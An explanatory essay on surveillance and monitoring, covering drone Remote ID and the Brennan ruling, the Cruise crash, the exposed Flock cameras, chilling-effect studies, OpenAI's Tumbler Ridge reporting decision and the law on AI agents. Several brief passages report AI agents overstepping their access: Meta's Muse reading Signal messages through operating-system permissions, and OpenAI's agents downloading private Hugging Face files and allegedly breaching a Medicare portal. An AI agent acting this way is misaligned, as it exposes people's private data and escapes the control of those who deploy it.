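A drone's Remote ID signal travels over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone nearby can read it with a smartphone app. Owners of older drones can attach a module that broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. Judge Pillard explains in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022) that a drone with neither built-in Remote ID nor a module may fly only within its pilot's sight in areas that the FAA has set aside. Drones must broadcast an update at least once a second and give their position to within 100 feet, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft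 System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-sponsored research alliance.

A drone's Remote ID message doesn't contain a name. Owners register the serial number with the FAA, which keeps their names and contact details in a non-public database. The FAA therefore compares Remote ID to a licence plate. But a licence plate is legible only from a few yards away, and it doesn't give the driver's location. Remote ID can lead police officers or angry neighbours to the pilot even when they can't see the drone.

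The required message has no cryptographic signature either, so the serial number is only a claim, like the name in a User-Agent string.

### How many drones take part

A network of Remote ID sensors can't measure compliance because it detects only the drones that broadcast, so ASSURE reports registrations instead. In April 2025, owners had recorded Remote ID equipment for 207,665 of 415,095 commercial registrations (50%) and 139,166 of 456,169 recreational ones (31%), or about 40% overall.

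McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, describes these as the shares of drones "actually broadcasting", which goes further than the data. A registered transmitter may be broken, and the figures leave out people who never register, so the share that broadcasts could well be lower. Rupprecht Law, the firm of a lawyer who challenged the rule in court, concluded that 4,612 (62%) of the registered aircraft it examined from DJI and three other makers appear not to comply. That count covers only a subset of drones, so it isn't a national estimate.

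So many drones don't broadcast their identity that a missing broadcast is only weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose 100 drones fly near a stadium in a season, and five have pilots who mean harm and don't broadcast. If only 40% of the other 95 broadcast, 57 harmless drones are also silent, and a silent drone has an 8% chance of being one of the five. If 95% of the harmless drones broadcast, the chance would be about 51%. As with signed web requests, identification helps single out bad actors only once most honest users take part.

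Police also need other equipment to find the silent drones. Cuarto Poder's *Avala EE. UU. tecnologías para detectar drones* reports on a US Justice Department legal opinion, which concludes that detecting drones by sound, camera, infrared or radar generally doesn't break federal wiretapping law because these methods don't intercept communications. Since July 2026, state and local officers have been able to take online training to qualify to detect and track drones, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). To disable or seize a drone, they need in-person training from the FBI.

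Even a drone that broadcasts can be hard to catch. McNabb reports that sensors pick up signals reliably within about a mile and almost never beyond ten miles. Most flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than 35 minutes, so an officer has little time to reach the pilot.

A monitoring system can also detect a drone correctly but wrongly flag its flight as unauthorised. The researchers compared drones detected near airports with the FAA's automated flight approvals and found many flights without a matching approval. McNabb concludes that many took place without permission. ASSURE is more cautious, because pilots can hold other kinds of authorisation that don't appear in that database. An airport that treated every unmatched flight as a violation would raise false alarms about authorised pilots.

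### The privacy challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson*

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and retailer, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule. He argued that making every drone reveal its pilot's location amounts to constant surveillance without a warrant, which would violate the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The court ruled against him in July 2022.

Because Brennan challenged the whole rule before anyone had enforced it against him, he had to show that no application of it could be lawful, not just that it could be abused.

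Pillard, writing for the court, started from the fact that people fly drones in the open, where others can see them. Brennan objected that a pilot might stand in a private garden behind a hedge. Pillard replied that the rule exempts flights indoors and in netted enclosures, and that nothing in the record suggested most pilots fly from hidden places.

Courts have sometimes found that tracking people in public is a search, so Pillard also had to explain why Remote ID was different. She gave three reasons. First, the rule makes owners install a transmitter but doesn't tell the police to monitor it. Second, the signals are local and flights are short. Recreational pilots fly about seven times a month for a total of 94 minutes, while the Supreme Court had objected to 127 days of phone location records in one case and 28 days of GPS tracking of a car in another. Third, the rule lets only the FAA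 match a serial number to its owner.

Whether the flight data would be stored mattered to the second of these reasons. The FAA had originally proposed that drones also report over the internet to private companies, which would have logged the flights for the FAA to use later. It dropped that plan and told the court it did not intend to collect the broadcasts.

The ruling still allows a pilot to challenge a particular use of the data. It doesn't decide whether the government could justify a search on other grounds, such as aviation safety.

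### What has changed since the ruling

Private companies and researchers now collect the broadcasts. The sensors in the ASSURE study sent what they received to a company's server over the mobile network, and produced 4.6 million data points from more than 6,000 flights. DroneXL (2026) reports that a follow-on study uses 166 sensors at 64 locations. Virtower (2026), which sells airport monitoring, is adding Remote ID detection, including the pilot's location, to a network of more than 500 airports. Several private organizations are therefore building parts of the central log that the FAA abandoned.

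Access to owners' names is widening too. In June 2025 an executive order from the White House (2025) gave the FAA 60 days to provide federal, state and local agencies with automated real-time access to the personal information linked to Remote ID signals, as far as the law permits. Police can also use an FAA tool called DiSCVR to look up registrations and flight approvals. It helps them rule out drones that are flying legally, which may reduce unnecessary police visits to pilots.

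The FAA holds in *Unmanned Aircraft Remote Identification Message Elements* that a drone pilot has no more right to keep their location private than the pilot of a manned aircraft does. This position is reasonable for one flight over a park but weaker for a year of stored flights. A hobbyist who flies seven times a month produces 84 records a year, all with the same serial number. If most of those flights begin in the same garden, location data accurate to 100 feet is enough to narrow the pilot's address to a few houses, without access to the FAA's database. The serial number links the flights in the same way that a stable agent code lets a clinic and a pharmacy recognise the same patient.

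These changes weaken two of Pillard's reasons, that the signal is local and that only the FAA has access to names. A challenge like Brennan's would probably still fail, because the rule has many lawful applications. A pilot whom the police had tracked using months of stored broadcasts would have a much better case.

### Labels on delivery robots and cars

People can get close enough to a robot on a pavement to read a printed label, so a label can serve most of the purposes of Remote ID without broadcasting anything about the robot's route or customer. Florida, for example, requires a delivery robot to carry its operator's name and contact details and a unique number. Permits give a city a company it can hold responsible. San Francisco introduced them in 2017 and at first allowed each company only three robots.

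Cars need a different kind of label, because the same car may drive itself on one stretch of road and have a human driver on the next. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise marker lamps, which light up while its automated system is driving. The California permit covered test cars, and Nevada's covered production cars from the 2026 model year. An officer who sees someone reading at the wheel can tell from the lamps whether that person is supposed to be watching the road.

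The lamp shows only whether the human driver or the automated system is in control, not how well the system is driving. Other drivers may also take advantage of the lamp, because someone who expects an automated car to brake every time has a reason to cut in front of it.

### How companies and police notice a fault

A driverless car continuously checks its own sensors and computers. If it detects a fault or a collision, it is designed to stop or pull over, and it can contact a remote worker for help. These checks work only if the software correctly identifies what has happened.

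On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked but struck her as well. Its software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The planned safety response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car dragged her about 20 feet towards the kerb, injuring her further.

US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. Cruise's first reports on this crash left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The regulator had relied on Cruise's account because Cruise held the video and the car's records. The same problem arose in OpenAI's incidents, where the organisation with the best evidence also had the most to lose from it.

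Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law may have nobody to ticket. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn, but they could only contact the company. Since 1 July 2026, a California law has allowed officers to issue the company a notice of noncompliance. These notices provide independent evidence of misconduct, but only when an officer happens to see it.

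### Cameras that look for unusual behaviour

Video anomaly detection is meant to pick out the moments in a fixed camera's footage that deserve attention. *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Sultani, Chen and Shah, 2018) introduced a widely used test for it, built from 1,900 surveillance videos. Half contain events such as robberies, fights or road accidents, and the rest show ordinary activity.

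Marking the exact moment of every incident would have taken too long, so the researchers labelled each training video only as normal or anomalous. Their method works like this:

1. It divides each video into 32 segments.
2. A model gives each segment a score for how anomalous it looks.
3. Training pushes the highest score in an anomalous video above the highest score in a normal one.

The model has to identify on its own which segment contains the incident. In the test videos, a random anomalous frame scored higher than a random normal one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model wrongly flagged 1.9% of the normal footage, while an older method they tested flagged 27.2%.

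At a rate of 1.9%, a camera running 24 hours a day would flag about 27 minutes of ordinary activity daily, and 60 cameras would flag about 27 hours. Later systems score considerably higher on the same videos, so these figures shouldn't be applied to a current product, but a buyer can do the same calculation with the product's own rate.

The test also differs from a real street in ways that a better score doesn't fix. Its videos came from YouTube and LiveLeak, where people tend to upload footage because something happened in it. About half of the test videos contain an incident, a far higher share than in footage from a real street. The test also lacks the shadows, deliveries and school runs particular to any one street.

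Anomaly detectors can flag people and activities that are rare but harmless. In a well-known set of campus videos from the University of California San Diego, the anomalies on a pedestrian path include cyclists, skateboarders and a few people in wheelchairs, none of whom is doing anything wrong. A detector trained on this footage could send a guard to check on a wheelchair user every time she used the path. It would probably also flag a delivery robot that was operating normally.

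A city that wants to know whether robots are blocking pavements would do better to define that event directly. A rule based on how long a robot has stood still on a crossing is narrower than a general search for unusual behaviour, and it doesn't require analysing how people walk.

### Robots and robotaxis as cameras

The machines also record the people around them. Waymo's Jaguar robotaxis carry 29 cameras, along with radar and laser sensors, to cover every direction. As with delivery robots, almost everyone in their footage is a bystander.

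Police have taken an interest in footage from driverless cars and delivery robots. A 2022 San Francisco police training document described driverless cars as recording their surroundings continuously and noted that they could help with investigations. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo car while looking for a hit-and-run driver. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Los Angeles, gave police footage after two men tried to steal one of its robots.

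The Serve case is the easiest to defend, since the company was the victim and the footage showed the crime. In a hit-and-run, the victim also has a strong interest in the video, though the car that recorded it just happened to be there. A request for everything a fleet recorded near a protest or clinic during one evening is harder to justify, because nearly everyone in the footage would be irrelevant to the case. Waymo says it generally asks for a warrant or court order and resists overly broad requests. This policy protects bystanders only as long as the company keeps it, and they have no contract with Waymo to rely on.

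How long a company keeps video determines how much police can request later. A robotaxi company needs video of a crash for months, but it has much less reason to keep video of an uneventful trip down a residential street. If it deleted video of uneventful trips after two days, police who got a warrant the following week would find nothing. That would protect the privacy of most bystanders, but it would sometimes lose evidence of a serious crime.

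A patient who dislikes the detection script on a clinic's website can close the page or telephone, but a pedestrian has no similar way to avoid being filmed by a robot, drone or driverless car. She may not know which company filmed her, in which case she can't ask for a copy of the footage or have it deleted. Putting the operator's name on the machine therefore helps people find out who is watching them, as well as whom to blame for an accident.

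### The exposed Flock cameras

Monitoring equipment can itself cause a breach. Flock sells licence-plate readers and other cameras to police forces, schools and other organisations in the United States. Its Condor cameras are designed to follow people rather than vehicles, and can automatically turn and zoom in on faces. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that anyone on the internet could access at least 60 Condor cameras without a username or password.

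Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and technologist, first found the cameras. He and the security researcher Jon Gaines located many of them with a search engine for internet-connected devices. A reporter then confirmed the exposure by standing in front of a camera in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself live on his phone. Jordan later said the count had grown to nearly 70 and that some cameras were still exposed, according to WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*.

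Outsiders could see children on playground swings and a woman walking her dog. One camera zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him along a path in Brookhaven, Georgia. A few minutes later, he appeared on another exposed camera further along. The picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. Jordan said he had used the footage and freely available tools to identify specific people.

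The OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, classes the cameras' exposure as actual harm rather than a potential risk. It highlights the images of unattended children.

The automatic tracking made the leak worse than one from an ordinary open webcam. A wide, fixed view of a park shows small figures, most of them hard to recognise. A camera that picks out each passer-by and zooms in makes people easier for a stalker to identify and follow. Anyone could also download 30 days of video from each camera, so 60 cameras could have exposed up to 1,800 days of footage. Keeping only one day of video per camera would have limited this to 60 days.

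Visitors could also open the control panels, read the logs and change the settings. With that access, someone might have pointed a camera away from an incident, so the exposure threatened the cameras' usefulness as evidence as well as people's privacy.

A password would have kept out strangers, but not people to whom Flock gives access. In a separate incident, Flock accidentally exposed training material and a panel that tracked its data workers' tasks. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* reports that workers in the Philippines were reviewing and classifying footage, including images of people and vehicles in the United States, to train the software. Pedestrians who noticed a Flock camera would have had little reason to suspect that a worker overseas might be labelling their images.

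## What monitoring costs the people who are watched

An AI agent's activity log can show what its user does in private and why, whereas Flock's exposed cameras showed what people did in public parks. Monitoring can expose what people told their agents, let others guess their health or politics, lead them to censor themselves, and put innocent people under suspicion. Companies can also reuse the records for new purposes, and whoever holds the records gains power over the people in them.

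### What a workplace agent's log reveals

Suppose an employee asks her company's agent to clear next Tuesday afternoon, because she has a hospital scan, and to deal with her unanswered email. A full log of the job might include the following:

| What the agent does | What the log may contain | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the request | The scan, in her own words | The employee |
| Reads her calendar | A union meeting and her son's therapy | The employee, her son and her colleagues |
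| Searches her mailbox | A colleague's message about his divorce | The colleague |
| Changes a train ticket | Her home station and card details | The employee |
| Drafts replies | An angry answer to her manager that she deleted | The employee and her manager |

An employer that runs the email system may already have access to an employee's messages. A log of her AI agent's activity adds the reasons she gave the agent and the drafts she decided not to send. Monitoring also affects bystanders, such as a colleague who wrote to her without knowing that an agent would read his message or that a monitor might store it.

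It's hard to monitor an agent without seeing some of its user's private information. To judge whether the agent was right to move a meeting, for example, a reviewer has to know what the user asked for, so the user's request is often both the most useful line in the log and the most private.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, makes a similar point about personal agents. In Observer's *Signal Chief Meredith Whittaker Sounds Alarm On Agentic A.I.’s Privacy Threat* (2025), she says an agent needs the user's calendar, credit card, browser, contacts and messages to book a restaurant for the user and their friends. A log doesn't have to copy everything the agent can open, but somebody has to decide what to leave out.

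Even when a log leaves out the text of an agent's messages, people who read it can still make guesses about the employee the agent works for. If the log shows only that the agent contacts a cancer clinic every third Monday and a pharmacy the next day, a reader may conclude that the employee is having treatment, but she may be making the arrangements for her mother. If nobody tells her about the guess, she can't correct it.

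Wrong guesses about politics can be just as serious. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* cites reports that in early 2025 the US government used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, under an effort called "Catch and Revoke". Those students could choose what to post, but an agent's log could also reveal donations, private messages and the articles a student asked it to summarise.

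### Agents built into phones and computers

An employer can restrict its agent to work accounts, but an agent built into a phone's operating system may be able to read whatever appears on the screen, including messages from people who chose an encrypted app to keep them private.

Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. But the recipient's screen has to show the text, and an agent that can see the screen can copy it to another company's servers without breaking the encryption. On 20 November 2026, Signal said it would block screenshots on phones by default to stop this, according to The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026). Whittaker called the protection "incomplete", and Signal can't reliably offer it on Apple's computers.

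Reuters found that Meta's agent Muse had used operating-system permissions to read Signal messages on an Apple computer and an Android phone, bypassing Meta's official tool for connecting to other apps. The Korea Times reports that an Apple update has since closed the route Signal had described on Apple computers.

Signal users can switch the block off, so one member of a group can still let an agent read everyone's messages. If each of the other 19 people in a group has a 10% chance of using such an agent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%.

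Privacy International's director, Gus Hosein, calls the phone probably the most sensitive device in a person's life. He argues that a phone's protections normally keep a thief from getting access to that whole life, and that letting agents in undoes them. Udbhav Tiwari of Signal worries that governments could make technology companies hand over the data agents have collected, instead of breaking encryption or installing spyware. Both spoke to Politico, and Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane* retells its report in Romanian.

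Apple, Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's claims. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Meta replied that Muse is private, safe and secure by design and that the company works constructively with regulators. Antena 3 reports that Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the UK's data protection regulator.

Tiwari said that billions of devices constantly spying on their users would make Edward Snowden's revelations "look like a joke". His comparison goes further than the evidence, because Snowden's 2013 leaks exposed mass surveillance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was already carrying out, whereas Tiwari is describing what companies and governments could do with agents. How serious the risk becomes will depend largely on whether an agent processes the screen on the device and what its maker stores, which Meta's general assurance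 does not specify.

### What people stop reading and saying

People may avoid lawful activities because they think somebody could be watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Snowden's leaks let researchers look for one, because so many people learned about the surveillance at the same time.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell 19% after the June 2013 leaks, from 2.78 million a month to 2.25 million. To separate a sudden change from a gradual one, he fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013.

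| Articles | Fall in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | More than 30% | No significant change |
| The same, without "Hamas" | Just under 25% | Turned from rising to falling |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | 26% | Turned from rising to falling |
| 23 on domestic security agencies | 19%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Continued to rise |

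The evidence for an immediate fall is fairly good. Penney found a fall about 10 percentage points larger than the 15% fall across Wikipedia. That difference is twice the 5% fall that Marthews and Tucker found in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker, because the effect appears only when Penney leaves out the article on Hamas. That article's views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, and the second rise, near the end of the study, pulled the later trend upwards. Excluding the article was reasonable, but the main long-term result then depends on that one choice. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that the fall in Google searches lasted only a few months.

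Penney uses the articles on security agencies to show what would have happened without fear of surveillance. Their 19% fall isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that it really differed from the 26% fall for terrorism articles. The contrast is clearer, at 7% against 25%, after Penney corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 could also have drawn readers to terrorism articles just before the leaks, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

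Page views can't show who stayed away, why, or whether they read about the subject elsewhere. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is below the midpoint, though he takes it as a sign of avoidance.

An experiment can get closer to people's reasons. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq (Elektor, *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*). She was studying how knowing about surveillance and accepting it as necessary affect whether people express minority views, according to her abstract (reproduced in Schneier, 2016, *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions*).

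People who supported surveillance adapted the most. Stoycheff explains in Mic's *Online Surveillance Scares Us From Speaking Out* that when these people thought somebody was monitoring them, they expressed only opinions they believed the majority shared. People who merely tolerated surveillance did the same to a lesser degree, and together the two groups made up most of the participants.

This kind of self-censorship can leave the total amount of discussion unchanged. Suppose 60 people hold the majority view and 40 the minority view, and half of each group posts one comment, for 30 majority comments and 20 minority ones. If surveillance changes those numbers to 36 and 14, there are still 50 comments, but the minority's share has fallen from 40% to 28%. A company that tracked only the total number of messages would see no effect.

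The experiment is limited because participants were reacting to a fictional post, so they risked little by speaking up. Stoycheff also couldn't randomly assign people to approve of surveillance, and those who approve may conform more for reasons other than their approval.

Surveys are easier to run, but their results are less reliable. According to The Week's *Poll*, the Pew Research Center found that 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the NSA's surveillance in person, while 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about it on those sites. A post reaches more people and lasts longer than a conversation, so fear of the government is only one possible reason for the difference. Penney also warns that people tend to express more concern about privacy in surveys than they show in their behaviour.

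Both studies are about government surveillance, so their numbers don't apply to AI monitoring by a company or an employer. People might worry less about software than about an intelligence agency, but they might worry more about a manager who can dismiss them.

To test whether monitoring discourages people from asking about their health, a deployer could give a randomly chosen half of its new users a prominent notice that a monitor may examine their sessions, and the other half its usual notice. If 10% of users normally ask about their health, a test with about 3,200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. It would measure only the effect of the more prominent notice, not what people would say if nobody monitored them.

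### When a company tells the police

In June 2025, an automated review at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for messages about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, then closed the account without doing so. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner shot dead eight people in British Columbia, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning, and it contacted the police only after the shooting.

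Victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district are suing OpenAI. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports their claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities. British Columbia also accuses OpenAI of giving a banned user access to ChatGPT again, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. If that is true, any protection from closing the account was brief. No court has tested these claims.

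One of the plaintiffs, whose wife was killed at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist because some people use ChatGPT like one. California courts have held that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. On 18 November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It argues that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US constitution's guarantee of free speech protects conversations with chatbots.

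Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued after meeting OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also reports arguments for caution. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, says people wouldn't want Google to monitor their email and report on it, and he sees no significant difference with chatbots. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, thinks compulsory reporting would add to the risks of companies holding so much sensitive information.

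Geist's comparison is a strong argument against making companies search everyone's conversations. It is a weaker argument against making them report a threat that their staff have already read and judged credible, because much of the privacy loss has already happened. But the two duties are hard to separate, because a company that can be sued for failing to report has a reason to search more widely and report doubtful cases. It may instead stop looking so that it has nothing to report.

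Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A monitor flags 90 of the 100 and 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 innocent people. If staff dismiss 95% of the innocent cases and 10% of the real ones, they report 81 attackers and about 500 innocent people to the police.

Suppose the company lowers its threshold, so that staff dismiss only 80% of the innocent cases and 5% of the real ones. The police then hear about four or five more attackers and 1,500 more innocent people, who may include novelists, worried parents and people frightened by their own thoughts. Some people would accept that many reports of innocent people to prevent a massacre. The harm depends on whether the police respond with a phone call or an armed raid, and on whether people who need help stop talking about violent thoughts.

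OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. It told Solomon in a letter that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers a case, and that it would report the same account today. That decision is easier in hindsight. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would also need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law that would require reports of clear threats and send difficult cases to an independent group of experts. The paper concedes that the law might not settle a case like Tumbler Ridge. The experts would have no commercial interest in the decision, which would be an improvement, but more people would have to read the conversations.

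The case concerned a chatbot. An agent's log could also include searches and purchases, which would give reviewers better evidence of a real plan but more innocent details to misread.

### New purposes and power over the records

Even records that never lead to an accusation can be reused for another purpose. In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that OpenAI had trained early ChatGPT models on personal information without valid consent. The information included health conditions and political views, and many users didn't know OpenAI was training on their data, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance* lists users' conversations among the sources.

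OpenAI promised changes, including clearer notices and a formal policy on how long it keeps personal information. The federal regulator considers the matter conditionally resolved, while those in British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved. The findings concern training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not logs from safety monitoring. But they show why a promise to use logs only for safety needs an outside check, since detailed records of how people and agents complete tasks would also be valuable for training or advertising.

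A company that holds the records can also influence what others can prove. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to show police the Tumbler Ridge conversations. It is now trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed in court, McIntyre reports. British Columbia's privacy regulator asked for information about those interactions in February 2026 and ordered OpenAI to produce it in September. OpenAI is challenging that order too, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). There may be good reasons to keep some messages private, for instance if they discuss other people, but the families and the regulator can't properly assess those reasons without access to the messages.

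The imbalance is similar at work. A manager who wants to dismiss the employee from the earlier example could search a year of her agent's logs for mistakes. She can't search the same logs for evidence that she did her job well unless the company gives her access.

### When monitoring protects more people than it exposes

Unmonitored agents can also violate people's privacy. The booking agent gave a clinic the patient's whole medication list, and OpenAI's agents downloaded private files from Hugging Face and allegedly hacked into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Without monitoring, the people affected might never find out.

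The comparison depends heavily on how many innocent sessions reviewers read. Take the deployer with 10 million sessions a day, 1,000 of them unauthorised. Suppose half of the unauthorised sessions would each send data about 20 people to a stranger, and every session a reviewer reads contains data about 10 people. With the error rates from the earlier example, the result is:

| | One automated check | Two automated checks |
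|---|---|---|
| Sessions that reviewers read | 50,945 | 1,355 |
| People whose data reviewers see | 509,450 | 13,550 |
| People protected from a leak | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| People exposed per person protected | 54 | 1.6 |

With two checks, monitoring reduces total harm to privacy if a leak to a stranger is more than 1.6 times as bad as exposure to a reviewer. That is plausible if the reviewer is bound to secrecy and has no connection to the user. With one check, the leak would have to be 54 times as bad. The calculation assumes that the monitor stops every leak it catches and that reviewers never overlook a real case. It also leaves out the risk that someone steals the stored logs.

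The case for monitoring is strongest when an agent can reach many people's data and has no user whose requests a monitor would reveal, as in OpenAI's cyber tests in July. Reading those agents' reasoning as they worked would not have exposed any customer's conversations, and acting on it could have protected Hugging Face and its users.

An employer that keeps every request to a workplace agent for a year to see who works hardest exposes information about all of its staff and the people who write to them. This monitoring doesn't prevent any leaks, because nobody is checking whether the agent sends data to the wrong place.

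## What the law requires, allows and forbids

Whether an employer may keep such records depends mainly on privacy laws written before AI agents existed. Lawmakers have begun to deal with AI directly, but as of December 2026 most measures that mention agents are still bills.

### Telling people and telling websites

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A booking agent that telephones a clinic would have to tell the receptionist that it is an AI. An agent that fills in the clinic's web form isn't interacting directly with anybody, so the rule probably doesn't apply. Nair (2026) reports that regulators took no enforcement action over agents' behaviour in the first five weeks, which is too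 short a period to show much.

California's AB 1609 covers companies' chatbots rather than customers' agents. The governor has signed it, and under the state's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must disclose that a customer-service chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Penalties are up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, which will matter to a business of that size only if each misleading conversation counts as a separate violation.

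Neither law makes an agent identify itself to a website. A US bill, the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), would require this. It defines a stealth bot as one that uses a site without first disclosing its identity and purpose, for example by failing to send an accurate User-Agent string. Three members introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, and the House referred it to its energy and commerce committee.

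The definition is broad enough to include the patient's booking agent, but the ban might not apply to it, because the office of one sponsor describes the ban as covering intentional deception in connection with generative AI services (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026). The law wouldn't stop a fraudster from copying a trusted agent's User-Agent string, so it would mainly put pressure on known companies that hide their agents. How much it revealed about users would depend on how specific the stated purpose had to be, since "acting for a user" reveals much less than the reason for the patient's visit.

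New York's legislature passed a narrower bill in June 2026, covering crawlers that visit news sites. The bill still needed the governor's signature after it passed, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* reports that violations could cost up to $15,000 a day.

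### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon used a law against hacking to try to keep an undeclared agent out of its store. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on users' computers and includes an assistant that can shop for them. Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents weren't allowed in the store. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent string that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

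The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, so the appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Amazon argued that Perplexity was directing the visit and responsible for it. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout.

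Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, sided with Perplexity on 4 August and lifted the ban. He concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. He also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity access the site. NDTV's *Amazon Loses US Court Ban On Perplexity's AI Shopping Tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms.

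Amazon's argument has some merit, since the assistant can't shop without instructions from Perplexity's servers. Smith's answer also depends on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Agent visits a shop from a computer that OpenAI hosts, so OpenAI's machines communicate with the shop's, and the ruling may not protect OpenAI in the same way. Smith limited the decision to the facts of the case. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

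The appeals court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon has amended its claims. In the latest ruling, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The judge has not decided whether Perplexity broke the law on those devices.

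OpenAI can't use Perplexity's defense for the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents weren't acting for an outside user. Intent is the harder question. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is nevertheless suing OpenAI under California's computer-access law.

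On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that could make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents. As with a duty to report threats, companies might respond by monitoring more if they were liable for carelessness, or by not looking if they were liable only for misconduct they knew about.

### Duties to keep logs and oversee agents

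The AI Act is in force, but its logging rules for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

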